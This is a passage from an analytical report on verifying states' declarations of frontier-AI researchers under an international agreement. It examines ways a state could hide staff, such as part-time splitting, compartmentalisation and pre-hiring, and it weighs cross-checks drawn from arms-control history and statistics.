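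If only D were outside the agreement, C could still report Dr R. as a resident who works for a foreign AI firm. If C were outside too, the verifier would depend on A and B. They could copy the American approach by requiring their citizens to report covered work anywhere in the world and prosecuting those who hadn't when they came home. Some would comply, as the Americans at YMTC did, but a researcher who had decided never to go home would have less to fear.

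Paired declarations would also miss people whom two governments agree to hide. If C and D were allies and both left Dr R. out, their lists would match. Such a deal would be risky, since each government would hold a secret that could embarrass the other, and alliances can end before a project does.

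## Could work be divided so that no individual has to be declared?

A state might hide a project without leaving any covered person off its list. An agreement would have to exempt people who have little to do with covered work, or the list would include support staff such as those who book the researchers' meeting rooms. If the state divides the project among enough people, each of them may do too little to reach the threshold for being declared. The personnel declaration would then be accurate and complete, even though it listed nobody on the project.

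Dividing up a project might not break any rule under an agreement that only monitors frontier work, but the project itself would still be a violation under a ban.

### What a threshold could measure

Negotiators could base a threshold on working time, role, seniority or access to computers and models.

A rule based on time might require the state to declare anyone who spends at least half of her working time on covered work. This is easy to write but hard to check, because often the only record of a researcher's hours is a timesheet that she or her employer fills in. The choice of threshold also matters. Someone who works 60 hours a week and spends 24 of them on a project is at 40 per cent, so a 20-hour threshold would require declaring her but a half-time threshold would not. If the state averages over a year, a person can work on the project full-time for five months and still be at only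 42 per cent. By taking turns, 240 people could fill 100 posts year-round this way, much as reservists could under the 90-day rule in CFE-1A.

A rule about roles might cover research scientists and research engineers. But employers write the job descriptions, and a state could change them, as it did for Dr M., the supposed maintenance engineer. It could also split a researcher's duties among several people so that no one's job looks like research.

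A seniority rule would produce a much shorter list. If it covered only the core contributors to GPT-4, for example, it would leave out 202 of the 287 people named. The state could shorten the list further by giving important work to junior staff, some of whom would do it well if David Luan is right about how quickly newcomers can excel.

An access rule might cover anyone who can run a job on more than a certain number of chips, or who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Computers can log access automatically, which would give a verifier better evidence than timesheets. But a few operators could run experiments for everyone else, so that only the operators had to be on the list. The rule would also miss a lot of early algorithmic research, which needs little hardware. A limit low enough to catch that research would cover many people with no connection to frontier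 AI.

### One hundred jobs, 250 people

Suppose a project needs the labour of 100 full-time people, and the threshold for declaring someone is half of their working time. If 100 people do the work full-time, the state must declare all of them. If each person instead spends 40 per cent of their time on it, the project needs 250 people, and the state doesn't have to declare any of them.

That calculation assumes that part-time work is as productive per hour as full-time work. But everyone on a project has to read messages, attend meetings and find out what the others have done. Suppose this takes four hours a week, however many hours a person works. Someone who works 40 hours then has 36 left for research, while someone who works 16 has 12, so the project now needs 300 people.

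| Time each person gives | People needed with no overhead | People needed with four hours' overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 49% | 205 | 231 |
| 40% | 250 | 300 |
| 19% | 527 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | Impossible |

The four hours are only an illustration, but they show why a lower threshold makes this route much harder. If the limit were a fifth of working time, the state would need about 1,000 people to stay under it. At a tenth, nobody below the limit would have any time left for research. A limit that low would also put many more people on the list, including professors who advise a company for half a day a week.

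The overhead would probably grow with the team. A team of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs, and a team of 250 has 31,125, more than six times as many. No project needs every pair to talk, and managers can divide people into small groups, but somebody then has to coordinate the groups.

Part-time work also causes delays. If a training run fails on a Tuesday and the person who understands the fault is at her other job until Thursday, the chips may stand idle. At the illustrative rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, 5,000 idle chips cost $300,000 a day. A state that trusts only 100 people could have each of them work 40 per cent of full-time hours, but a three-year project would take seven and a half years.

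More people would also have to keep quiet. At an illustrative leak rate of one person in 2,000 each year, the chance of exposure over three years is 14 per cent with 100 people, 31 per cent with 250 and 36 per cent with 300. It is also 31 per cent with 100 people over seven and a half years.

Finding the people may be the hardest part. A project that needs ten of the world's leading researchers full-time would need 25 of them at 40 per cent of their time, which is a sixth of the 150 people Luan said he would trust to lead such work. The 250 would also have the time of 150 full-time workers left over, so the state would need real jobs for them or a convincing story. Colleagues in those jobs might wonder where they went for two days a week.

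Scher suggests that inspectors borrow the methods companies use to catch employees with a secret second job, such as monitoring network activity and door-entry records. At a declared organisation, these methods could show that someone with a full-time post is there only three days a week, but not where she spends the other two.

### Workers who don't know the purpose

In the example so far, all 250 people may know what they are working on. A state could instead employ people full-time without telling them what their work is for. This is called compartmentalisation, and the Manhattan Project used it extensively.

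General Groves let workers know only what they needed for their jobs, and forbade them to discuss their work with anyone except designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between sites without his permission. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes a pledge of silence that every worker, scientist or builder, had to sign, but Groves didn't think signatures were enough. Many people learned what they had been working on only when they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima on the radio, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

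Not knowing a project's purpose wouldn't normally take someone below the threshold for declaration. The state would still have to declare an engineer who worked full-time on a banned training run but believed it was for a weather model. However, keeping staff unaware would reduce the number of people who could knowingly expose the project. If only 50 of the 250 part-timers knew its purpose, and only they could leak it, the chance of exposure over three years would fall from 31 per cent to 7 per cent.

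Compartmentalisation would also weaken some of the proposed checks. Scher describes a rule under which five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. He expects this to fail against a highly competent violator. In a compartmentalised organisation, the state could choose signatories who didn't know about the forbidden research, so none of them would have to lie.

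Interviews might still expose the work, as Baker and colleagues argue, even if the person interviewed doesn't know its purpose. Suppose a company declares that it only serves existing models, and a technician there spent the spring preparing a huge new collection of text. She may believe it was for a search engine. But if an interviewer shows her the declaration, she can point out that it doesn't mention her work.

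They also suggest a way to do this without revealing the company's secrets. The state would load its claims onto a computer, and the employee would read those that concern her work. Representatives of the state and the verifier would be in the room, but neither could see her screen or keyboard. The verifier would know that she had checked the claims, and the state's representative would find it harder to intimidate her.

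Interviews work only if the verifier talks to the right people. Baker and colleagues propose looking at publications and social media, testing whether each person knows what someone in that role should know, and checking whether the number of staff is normal for the work. They concede that a state with enough compartmentalisation and loyal employees might still get every accomplice to lie.

A personnel threshold makes the problem worse, because a verifier that picks interviewees from the declared list will never interview the people who fell below the threshold, however much they know. The state could therefore combine the two methods. The work would suffer, though, because somebody who works 16 hours a week without knowing the purpose needs very precise instructions, and somebody else has to write them.

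A stronger objection to both methods is that frontier training needs people who can see the whole system. Luan says that every decision in model training interferes with every other, which suggests that the work would be hard to divide into separate tasks. Even the Manhattan Project made an exception for its weapons designers. Scientists rebelled against the restrictions, and Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia at Los Alamos because he thought they were essential for solving difficult problems.

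Large AI teams divide their work. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to Gemini, and probably not all of them understood the entire system. But they could ask one another questions, which members of a compartmentalised team couldn't do freely. It seems likely that a project needs a core of people who understand most of it, while many others can work on smaller pieces.

Suppose 15 of the 100 full-time posts belong to this core and can't be divided. The other 85 posts would need 213 people, each filling 40 per cent of a post, for a total of 228. The state would still have to hide the 15 in some other way, perhaps by leaving them off the list illegally or giving them exempt military posts. Dividing the work would leave it with 15 covered people to hide instead of 100, but those 15 might be the best known.

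### Looking for a crowd just below the limit

When a rule takes effect at a certain number and people can choose which side of it to be on, more cases than expected tend to fall just below it. Economists call this bunching. A verifier could look for it in researchers' reported working time, such as an unusual number at 45 per cent and very few at 55.

In France in the 2000s, for example, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council of elected staff representatives and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and take on several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured the effect of these rules using tax records from 1995 to 2007. The records covered about 2.2 million firms a year, but the study's main results concern roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

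To estimate how many firms there should be at each size, they used a regularity found in many countries. The number of firms with *n* employees is roughly proportional to *n*^(−β), where β describes how quickly firms become rarer as size increases. They estimated β at about 1.8, which means there are about three and a half times as many firms with 20 employees as with 40.

The French figures followed this curve except near the limit, where there were too many firms with about 46 to 49 employees and too few with 50 to 58. Above that, the curve continued at a lower level, as if the rules had made all the larger firms a little smaller. From these distortions, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour for firms above the limit. They put the cost to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

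Firms also tended to stay just below the limit. Of those with 49 employees, 12 per cent had the same number the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that firms lying about their size could explain much of the bunching just below the limit. France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees, and employers who lied risked fines and prison. Staff at firms just below the limit also worked about 3.6 per cent longer than expected, which suggested that the firms really were avoiding new hires. Independent firms showed the bunching too, so it did not come only from companies that had split into smaller subsidiaries.

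But employers had entered the headcounts themselves, in a box on the tax return. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated each firm's size from social security records, in which employers report every employee individually, and the spike at 49 disappeared.

Askenazy and colleagues then compared the two figures for each firm from 2002 to 2015. Many firms got their headcount wrong even when they had nothing to gain, but the share that reported too few employees rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent around the limit. Firms that left out exactly one employee became much more common at a true size of 50, those that left out two at 51, and so on. Each of these omissions brought the reported headcount to exactly 49, which honest mistakes wouldn't do for so many firms.

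The firms risked little by doing this, because the number on the tax return generally didn't affect their tax, whereas mistakes in the social security records could lead to heavy fines. The false number could also help a firm avoid having a works council. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a policy brief on the same research, reports that the share of firms with a council jumped from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent when the declared size passed 49, but hardly changed when the true size reached 50. Trade unions looking for firms that ought to have a council could usually see only the declared figure.

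Garicano and colleagues also saw a break at 50 in headcounts from social security data, though a less clear one, while Askenazy and colleagues found none. Random errors can flatten a real spike, so its absence doesn't prove that firms were lying. Askenazy and colleagues answer that random errors should also have made many firms with 49 employees look as if they had 48, and they found no sign of this. The longer hours are also inconclusive, because if a firm with 51 employees reports 49, dividing its total hours by 49 makes each employee seem to work 4 per cent more.

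Much of the French bunching was therefore probably misreporting, though some firms may really have stayed small.

### Would bunching reveal a few hundred researchers?

Economists can count French firms on both sides of the 50-employee limit because a firm with 49 employees still files a tax return. A personnel declaration that names only people above the threshold would omit everyone below it. To check whether people are bunched just below the threshold, the verifier would need states to report everyone above a much lower level, such as a tenth of working time, and to give each person's share.

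Even then, the method could find only people whom the state admits are doing some covered work. There may be many such people under an agreement that permits but monitors frontier research, but under a ban the state would report that no one spends any time on it.

A verifier could detect large-scale splitting of work even among a few hundred researchers. Suppose that a state reports on 400 researchers, and that normally a tenth of them spend between 40 and 50 per cent of their time on covered work. The verifier would expect 40 people in that group, and random variation would usually leave the number between 28 and 52. Adding the 250 part-timers from the example would push it far above 52. Ten extra people wouldn't stand out, but they would supply the labour of only about four full-time researchers.

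Knowing how many researchers normally work just under the limit would be much harder. Two days out of five is 40 per cent, so honest part-time contracts would also cluster just below a limit of half. Many professors work part-time for companies, and some researchers divide their week between two projects. If 1,000 of a country's 20,000 researchers were usually in that range, an extra 250 would be far too many to be chance, but a new scheme for joint university and company posts could cause the same increase. The verifier could compare the figures with those from before the agreement or from other countries, if anyone had collected them.

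A state that expected this check could avoid a spike by giving people different shares of the work. If the shares ranged from 10 to 49 per cent and averaged 30, it would need 334 people instead of 250, before counting any overhead.

The state could also lie about the shares of working time it declares, as French employers apparently did about their headcounts. Social security records exposed the employers because they show how many people a firm pays, but they don't show how a researcher spent a given day. A verifier would need evidence such as door-entry records or computer logs. Without these, a spike at 40 per cent could mean either that 250 people were working part-time on the project or that their employers had under-reported their hours.

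If they really were part-time, the spike would be evidence of a false declaration only if the agreement counted the team's total labour instead of each person's. But it would still give the verifier their names, which a list restricted to people above the threshold would omit.

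## What if people are hired before a covered project formally begins?

A threshold based on working time applies only once covered work begins. A state could assemble a team before then, or break one up just before the first declaration is due. Either way, its declaration could be accurate when submitted.

Suppose a state expects an agreement within three years. It founds a weather-forecasting institute, hires 80 graduates and gives them practice in training large models, which is still legal. When the agreement enters into force, the state declares nobody at the institute, because they work on the weather. A year later it gives them a covered project. It should declare them from that day, but the verifier would see no burst of hiring or new building to draw attention to the institute. At an illustrative $200,000 per person per year, keeping the team in reserve for three years would cost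 $48 million, which a government able to fund a frontier project could probably afford.

A state could also move researchers out of covered posts shortly before the first declaration. Say a laboratory has 300 researchers, and the declaration must list its staff as of 1 January. In November, 45 of them move to a state-owned bank to work on fraud detection. The declaration then correctly lists the remaining 255. If the 45 go back to training models in March at another site, the state is in breach, but the verifier has never received their names.

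### How far back a declaration should reach

Arms control agreements usually cover earlier activity by setting a look-back date. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, a state must declare any chemical weapons production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, and any laboratory or test site it has used since then mainly to develop such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but its members agreed in 1991 to exchange information about past offensive and defensive research programmes, also going back to 1946. Neither arrangement requires states to list the people involved.

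A date so far in the past is useful because no government could have reorganised its programme in time to avoid it. If an AI agreement looked back only to the day it was signed, a state could move its 45 researchers the week before. The date would have to fall before serious negotiations began, perhaps well before. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so a look-back date of January 2023 could miss someone who helped train it and left that autumn.

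The agreement would also need to define what counted as covered work in years when nothing was forbidden. One option is to apply the new limit to old projects. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). They estimate that training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that amount, so the rule would cover the people who trained it. The rule would miss the 80 graduates if the state had kept their practice runs at half the limit.

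Security Council Resolution 1441, printed in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), entitled inspectors to the names of everyone "currently and formerly associated" with Iraq's work on ballistic missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The wording sets no cutoff date, so it covers people back to the start of each programme. It also sets no minimum level of involvement, so "associated" could include a driver. *Article IX* gives inspectors no such right to names. In Iraq, inspectors could also interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country, and help the person's family to travel.

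In January 2003 Hans Blix, who led the inspections of Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, told the Security Council that Iraq had supplied some 400 names of people involved in them. Inspectors in the 1990s had interviewed, or found in documents and other sources, more than 3,500 such people. Iraq then added about 80 names.

Searches after the invasion found no revived chemical or biological weapons programme, although a list that short had looked like concealment. Iraq may have been using a narrower definition of who had taken part, or cooperating as little as it dared. The inspectors could tell that the list was short only because their predecessors had spent years collecting names themselves.

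### Testing South Africa's account

South Africa took its nuclear weapons apart before it had to declare anything. It stopped making them in November 1989, when it had six complete devices and part of a seventh. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) records that the last highly enriched uranium from the weapons went back to the civilian nuclear corporation on 6 September 1991. South Africa's safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later.

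South Africa's first inventory described its stocks on 30 September. It included the uranium but, as the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes, did not mention the weapons programme. Drawing on his experience as an inspector there, Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa did not have to state where the uranium had come from or what it had been for. The agreement set no look-back date for weapons work. The hypothetical laboratory likewise did not have to mention its 45 former researchers.

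Other governments suspected that South Africa was hiding something, and the IAEA's members asked the agency to check that the inventory was complete. Inspectors did this with a material balance. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount in the product and waste, plus whatever remains in the machinery. If these add up to less than went in, the difference may be a measurement error or a hidden stock.

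To calculate the balance, the inspectors needed the plants' operating history. The rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992). Inspectors compared production figures with records of transfers between plants and, from 1980 onwards, with electricity consumption. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a transcript of inspectors' recollections from PNNL, an American government laboratory, one inspector describes reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The team also gave samples of the records to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which tested their age and confirmed the dates. The inspector says he never doubted the records, because after a while he could recognise the habits of the people who had filled them in.

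In September 1992 the agency reported apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of both enrichment plants, but "no evidence" that the inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete. Inspectors had also visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months later President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme. It turned out that South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests at Vastrap in the 1970s but never used them. The agency's statement was true, but it could easily have reassured readers more than it should have.

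One of the inspectors told PNNL that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, because South Africa had made far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. He was speaking with hindsight, but his reasoning is sound. Dismantling the weapons had left a large stock of material with no good civilian explanation. A state that disbanded an AI team would leave no such stock, except perhaps some chips.

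After the disclosure, inspectors interviewed the programme's principal staff and matched serial numbers on surviving components with logbooks. By September 1993 they could explain most of the discrepancy at the plant that had made the weapons material. Kelley estimates that the investigation of the weapons themselves took about 30 person-days in the field, while the uranium accounts took hundreds. Even though the government had promised access "anytime, anyplace to anyone", the IAEA did not formally conclude that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010, almost two decades after the first inventory.

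In 1993 the agency had still not explained the discrepancy at the second enrichment plant. It also had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, because staff had regarded it as ordinary metal. The government had destroyed the programme's documents in the week before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors had also agreed not to investigate foreign suppliers or experts, since the answers could have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley thinks these restrictions were reasonable and did not prevent a resolution, which seems right for an inquiry about uranium. But if the inquiry had been about a personnel list, identifying the foreign experts would have been one of its main tasks.

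A verifier could try a similar balance for people. If a laboratory had 500 researchers two years ago, and its payroll shows that 120 joined and 70 left, it should now have 550. If it declares 500, the verifier can ask about the other 50. But this would work only with a reliable starting figure, and it would miss anyone who had never been on the payroll. It would also be less exact than a balance for uranium, which obeys conservation laws, because a researcher can retire or become a manager.

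Old records are also useful only if someone keeps them. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its files on the daily work in South Africa in the late 1990s, and that somebody shredded some of them after they turned up in 2008.

### A list made before anyone signs

Before an agreement exists, a verifier can compile a baseline list of researchers from papers, patents and public job histories, without waiting for the declaring state's records. Researchers still have reasons to publicize their work at that stage, and the state can't later remove their names from foreign journals.

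Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, built something close to this for DeepSeek. They wanted to know where the company's researchers had trained, a question unrelated to arms control. They collected the 223 names on five papers that DeepSeek released between January 2024 and February 2025, then looked up each person in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research that links authors to their publications and institutions. They were able to review 211 of these people and found affiliations for 201. Thirty-one people had contributed to all five papers, which would give a verifier a reasonable first guess at the core of the team.

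The method has errors in both directions. The first of the five papers listed 86 official authors and 53 other contributors who did jobs such as data annotation, compliance and design. Forty of those contributors later became authors on other DeepSeek papers. A list of authors made after the first paper would have omitted all 40, although they were already working with the company.

Some of the job histories also look wrong. They list some DeepSeek authors as currently working at a children's hospital in Boston and at other medical organisations. Some authors appear only as a surname and initials, and the catalogue has probably merged different people with the same name in at least a few cases. Such errors have little effect on an estimate of what share of a team studied abroad, but a verifier who asked a government to account for the wrong person would lose time and some credibility.

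There would also be few foreign records to check for many of the names. In a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution, 145 of the 271 DeepSeek researchers with known affiliations had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Their university records, employment contracts and tax files are probably all in China. The 80 who have had an American affiliation should be easier to trace from outside China.

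### How quickly the list goes out of date

The update added two papers, from December 2025 and April 2026. The number of authors rose from 223 to 356, so at least 133 people, or 37 per cent of the new total, were not on the first list. Some of them may have worked at DeepSeek for years without credit rather than being new employees. Some of the 356 may also have already left, because companies sometimes credit former employees.

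The newcomers also seem harder to trace. The share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10 to 24 per cent. If the original authors' records had not changed, only 70 of the 133 new names would have had a known affiliation.

A whole profession probably changes more slowly than one fast-growing company. Suppose that a baseline list names all 10,000 relevant researchers in a country, and that each year the number of new entrants equals 15 per cent of the existing total. If nobody leaves, the population after *t* years is 10,000 × 1.15^*t*, and the share who were never on the list is

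1 − 1/1.15^*t*

After three years there are about 15,200 researchers, and 34 per cent of them were never on the list. If as many people leave each year as join, and those who leave are chosen at random, the total stays at 10,000 and the unlisted share after *t* years is 1 − 0.85^*t*, which is slightly higher.

| Years since the list was made | Never listed, if nobody leaves | Share of all researchers | Share if as many leave as join |
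|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 3,225 | 24% | 28% |
| 3 | 5,209 | 34% | 39% |
| 5 | 10,114 | 50% | 56% |

If a state picked 50 people at random after three years, about 33 of them would be on the list. But a state that knew about the list could take all 50 from the 5,209 newcomers. Luan's remark that newcomers need a few experienced colleagues suggests that a team made up only of newcomers would be risky for the project. Perhaps five of the 50 would have to be people with a record, and the verifier would have to notice those five.

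The verifier could slow the ageing of its list by adding new authors every year, as long as researchers kept publishing. But frontier companies already publish less than they used to, and under a ban, papers on covered work would stop. A graduate who joined a secret project straight from university might have no public work except a thesis. The 80 people at the weather institute might have published only on weather.

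It isn't clear how much these missing newcomers would matter. Someone who enters the field after a ban has never trained a frontier model, so the number of people with that experience would stop growing and then shrink. The old list would still name most of the people who have it, if companies had published their names.

Their skills would fade as well. Much of what a researcher knows about training concerns particular chips, software and failures that appear only at large scale, and she can't stay in practice without a large cluster. But AI skills go out of date quickly now because the field moves fast. If a ban slowed it, someone who last trained a large model in 2026 might still be close to the frontier in 2030. A state could also keep a team in practice with permitted work, as Iran apparently tried to do with its weapons scientists after 2003. So a baseline list would be more useful if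 it recorded when each person last worked on a large training run and what they had done since.

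## Which of these routes would later cross-checks catch?

A baseline list gives a verifier names to look for. The verifier then has to compare the personnel declaration with other records, such as payrolls, visas, scientific papers and chip orders, to find out what those people do now and who has joined them. A comparison is of little use if the state could have falsified both records.

The IAEA sorts its information by origin for this reason. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and what states volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the streams roughly once a year for each country. In a check on AI personnel, a payroll from the state would belong in the first stream with the declaration, although it may look like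 an independent record.

### Payroll, social insurance and travel

A verifier could take an old staff list and use social insurance records to check which employer now pays each person's contributions. The invented laboratory has 400 declared researchers and 30 undeclared colleagues on the payroll of an institute across the road. If 25 of the 30 used to work at the laboratory, their records would show the same change of employer at about the same time, and the verifier could ask what the institute does.

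Records of this kind exposed French employers who under-reported their staff, but the French state did not want to hide those employees. A declaring state could edit the records before handing them over. It could safely delete the records of a new graduate unknown to the verifier. Deleting those of someone on the baseline list is riskier, because the verifier expects to find her somewhere. She will also want her pension, so the state would probably have to keep a second, accurate set of records, and the clerks who maintained it would know it existed.

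Few governments would let foreigners search the records of every worker in the country. The verifier would more likely submit a list of names, and would need to include many chosen at random to avoid revealing whom it suspected.

Visa files are harder for the declaring state to alter, because the country that issues the visa keeps the application. An application for a work visa usually names the employer and describes the job, so visas are most useful for finding foreign contractors. They would reveal nothing about Dr R., who works from home, or about a researcher who never leaves her own country.

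Travel records also have gaps, which are easy to misread. British intelligence misread one early in the Second World War, while trying to find out whether German physicists were working on an atomic bomb.

### Peierls and the German lecture lists

In an oral history recording from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, says the intelligence service asked him how to investigate the matter. He listed the people most likely to take part, beginning with Werner Heisenberg, and suggested finding out whether they were away from their universities or had many visitors. The service replied that it was peculiar he should name Heisenberg, who had lectured in Cambridge in 1939, because it had no record of him ever leaving Britain. Heisenberg was in Germany, and presumably nobody had recorded his departure.

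Peierls was horrified and started his own investigation, using publications. Every semester the journal *Physikalische Zeitschrift* listed the physics lectures at every German university. He thought the lists were impossible to fake, because people at a university would notice if someone listed as lecturing wasn't. They showed nearly all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects. A similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, because so many physicists had left for war work.

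Heisenberg was one of the exceptions. He wasn't lecturing, and a Leipzig student working on a subject that would have interested him thanked another physicist, Hund, for help instead. Peierls also looked at a journal of abstracts to see who was summarising papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation, and found Karl Wirtz among them. From such clues he drew up a list of probable participants, though he admits he didn't get them all. His main conclusion, that Germany was doing some mild work but had no crash programme, turned out to be right.

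Peierls learned more from the lecture lists about the size of the German effort than about who was in it, because a crash programme would have emptied whole departments. A secret AI team of 100 would take only one in 200 from a pool of 20,000 researchers, and many of them would come from companies, which don't publish timetables. Professor K., the hypothetical statistician, would pass this check every term because she does give her lectures.

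A verifier could still learn something from course timetables, thesis acknowledgements that name supervisors, and the reviewer lists that some AI conferences publish. As with the German lectures, many people outside the government know whether these records are accurate. The records would be most useful against a state that moved several lecturers from one department at once.

### Flerov and the missing papers

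The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed missing papers rather than missing people. While serving with an air reconnaissance squadron, he followed uranium research in his spare moments. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he saw that foreign publications had stopped carrying articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war. He concluded that other countries had classified the work and were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to leading scientists and officials, including Stalin.

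Linda Hall Library adds that he found nothing from Britain, the United States or Germany for two years. It also says he read a journal that first appeared in 1958, so the details need some caution. The Nuclear Museum says he argued at a seminar in Kazan that the stalled Soviet programme should resume. His letters may have had less influence than the story suggests, since Soviet intelligence was also getting reports from spies in Britain.

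Flerov could draw his conclusion because physicists had no ordinary reason to stop writing about fission. Under a ban on frontier AI research, papers on the banned subjects would stop in honest and dishonest states alike, so the verifier would have to look for researchers who had supposedly moved to permitted work but published nothing on it.

Many researchers would go two years without publishing by chance. If a researcher publishes two papers a year on average, at random times, the probability of publishing nothing for two years is e^(−4), or about 1.8 per cent. Among 10,000 such researchers, roughly 180 would publish nothing in that time. If a secret team of 100 also stopped publishing, the verifier would have about 280 people to investigate. The real number would be higher, because researchers also stop publishing when they become managers, fall ill or join companies that don't let them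 publish.

The IAEA's Open Source Information System, which collects public material, could help with this work. It searches automatically for news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and ranks its likely relevance, then an analyst confirms or discards it. Krawec suggests that independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's consent, with tags for countries, companies, models and hardware. To find missing researchers, the database would also need to tag people, which raises privacy problems.

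### Two counts of the Warsaw Pact's soldiers

Sometimes a verifier's own total differs from the declared one. NATO was in this position for years at the talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR), which opened in Vienna in October 1973. It wanted each alliance to cut its ground forces in Central Europe to about 700,000, and it insisted that the two sides first agree on how many soldiers there were.

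The Warsaw Pact gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops. NATO's estimate was more than 150,000 higher, according to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981). To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count, or more than 260,000 by NATO's. More detailed figures in 1978 showed that the gap was greatest for Soviet and Polish forces. After both sides updated their data in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

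Part of the reason may have been that they counted different things. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people doing jobs that normally belonged to ground forces. A uniformed soldier who worked on construction projects, for example, might appear only in the West's count.

The West asked for figures for each division and a longer discussion of the counting rules. The East replied that the West was using the dispute to find out how Eastern forces were organised. Brady notes that the West couldn't guarantee that the extra detail would settle the dispute. Each side also had a motive to prefer its own number, since the size of the Eastern withdrawal depended on the count. Bluth, drawing on archives that opened later, writes that the East sought to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. The Western number was also a compromise. CIA's *Intelligence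 and the MBFR Talks* mentions a "bureaucratic mechanism" for reaching estimates that all the NATO governments could accept.

The MBFR talks ended in 1989 without an agreement, but by then Soviet leaders had become more willing to publish their numbers. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records Soviet defence minister Dmitri Yazov telling his allies in July 1988 that their figures had to be exact. He said the opponent already knew them to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks and would accuse the Pact of lying if it published lower ones.

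He may have overestimated NATO. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reports that in January 1989 the Pact declared 59,500 tanks, 8,000 more than NATO's estimate. The definitions may have differed again. *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American official still called the Pact's numbers "in the right ballpark" and thought they could help the new talks that opened that March.

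A gap of the same proportion in a declaration of 8,000 AI researchers would be about 1,500 people. The state could say they were ordinary software engineers, and the verifier couldn't show otherwise without an agreed definition of a covered person. Names would help, because the two sides could at least argue about particular people.

### Estimating how many people are on neither list

With two lists of names, a verifier can also estimate how many people are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

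Suppose that a state declares 8,000 researchers. The verifier has an independent list of 5,000, compiled from papers, patents and public job histories, and 3,600 people are on both. The declaration therefore includes 3,600 of the 5,000, or 72 per cent. If it includes the same share of all researchers, the total is

8,000 × 5,000 / 3,600 ≈ 11,100

The two lists together name 9,400 different people, so about 1,700 would be on neither. The verifier doesn't know who those 1,700 are, but it can ask the state about each of the 1,400 people who are on its own list and not in the declaration. Many of these omissions will have an innocent explanation, such as a change of career or a job below the threshold.

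The formula assumes that a person's chance of being on one list does not depend on her chance of being on the other. A state that hides people makes this false. If it has 400 secret researchers who publish nothing, they are on neither list and affect none of the three numbers, so the estimate stays at 11,100 while the true total is 11,500.

Leaving people off the declaration can lower the estimate. If the state removes 300 names and none of them are on the independent list, the overlap stays at 3,600 and the estimate falls to about 10,700. If all 300 are on that list, the overlap falls to 3,300 and the estimate rises to about 11,700, which might alert the verifier.

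The estimate can also be too low when nobody is hiding, because well-known researchers are more likely to be on both lists. The next table splits the same 8,000 declared researchers into two groups and applies the formula to each.

| Group | Declared | On the independent list | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known researchers | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,150 | 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 3,500 | 1,500 | 450 | 11,667 |
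| Sum of the two groups | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 16,667 |
| One calculation for everybody | 8,000 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 11,111 |

The verifier would miss more than 5,000 people if it didn't split the list. It can correct for differences it knows about, such as seniority or employer, but it can't correct for a state's decision to keep particular people off both lists.

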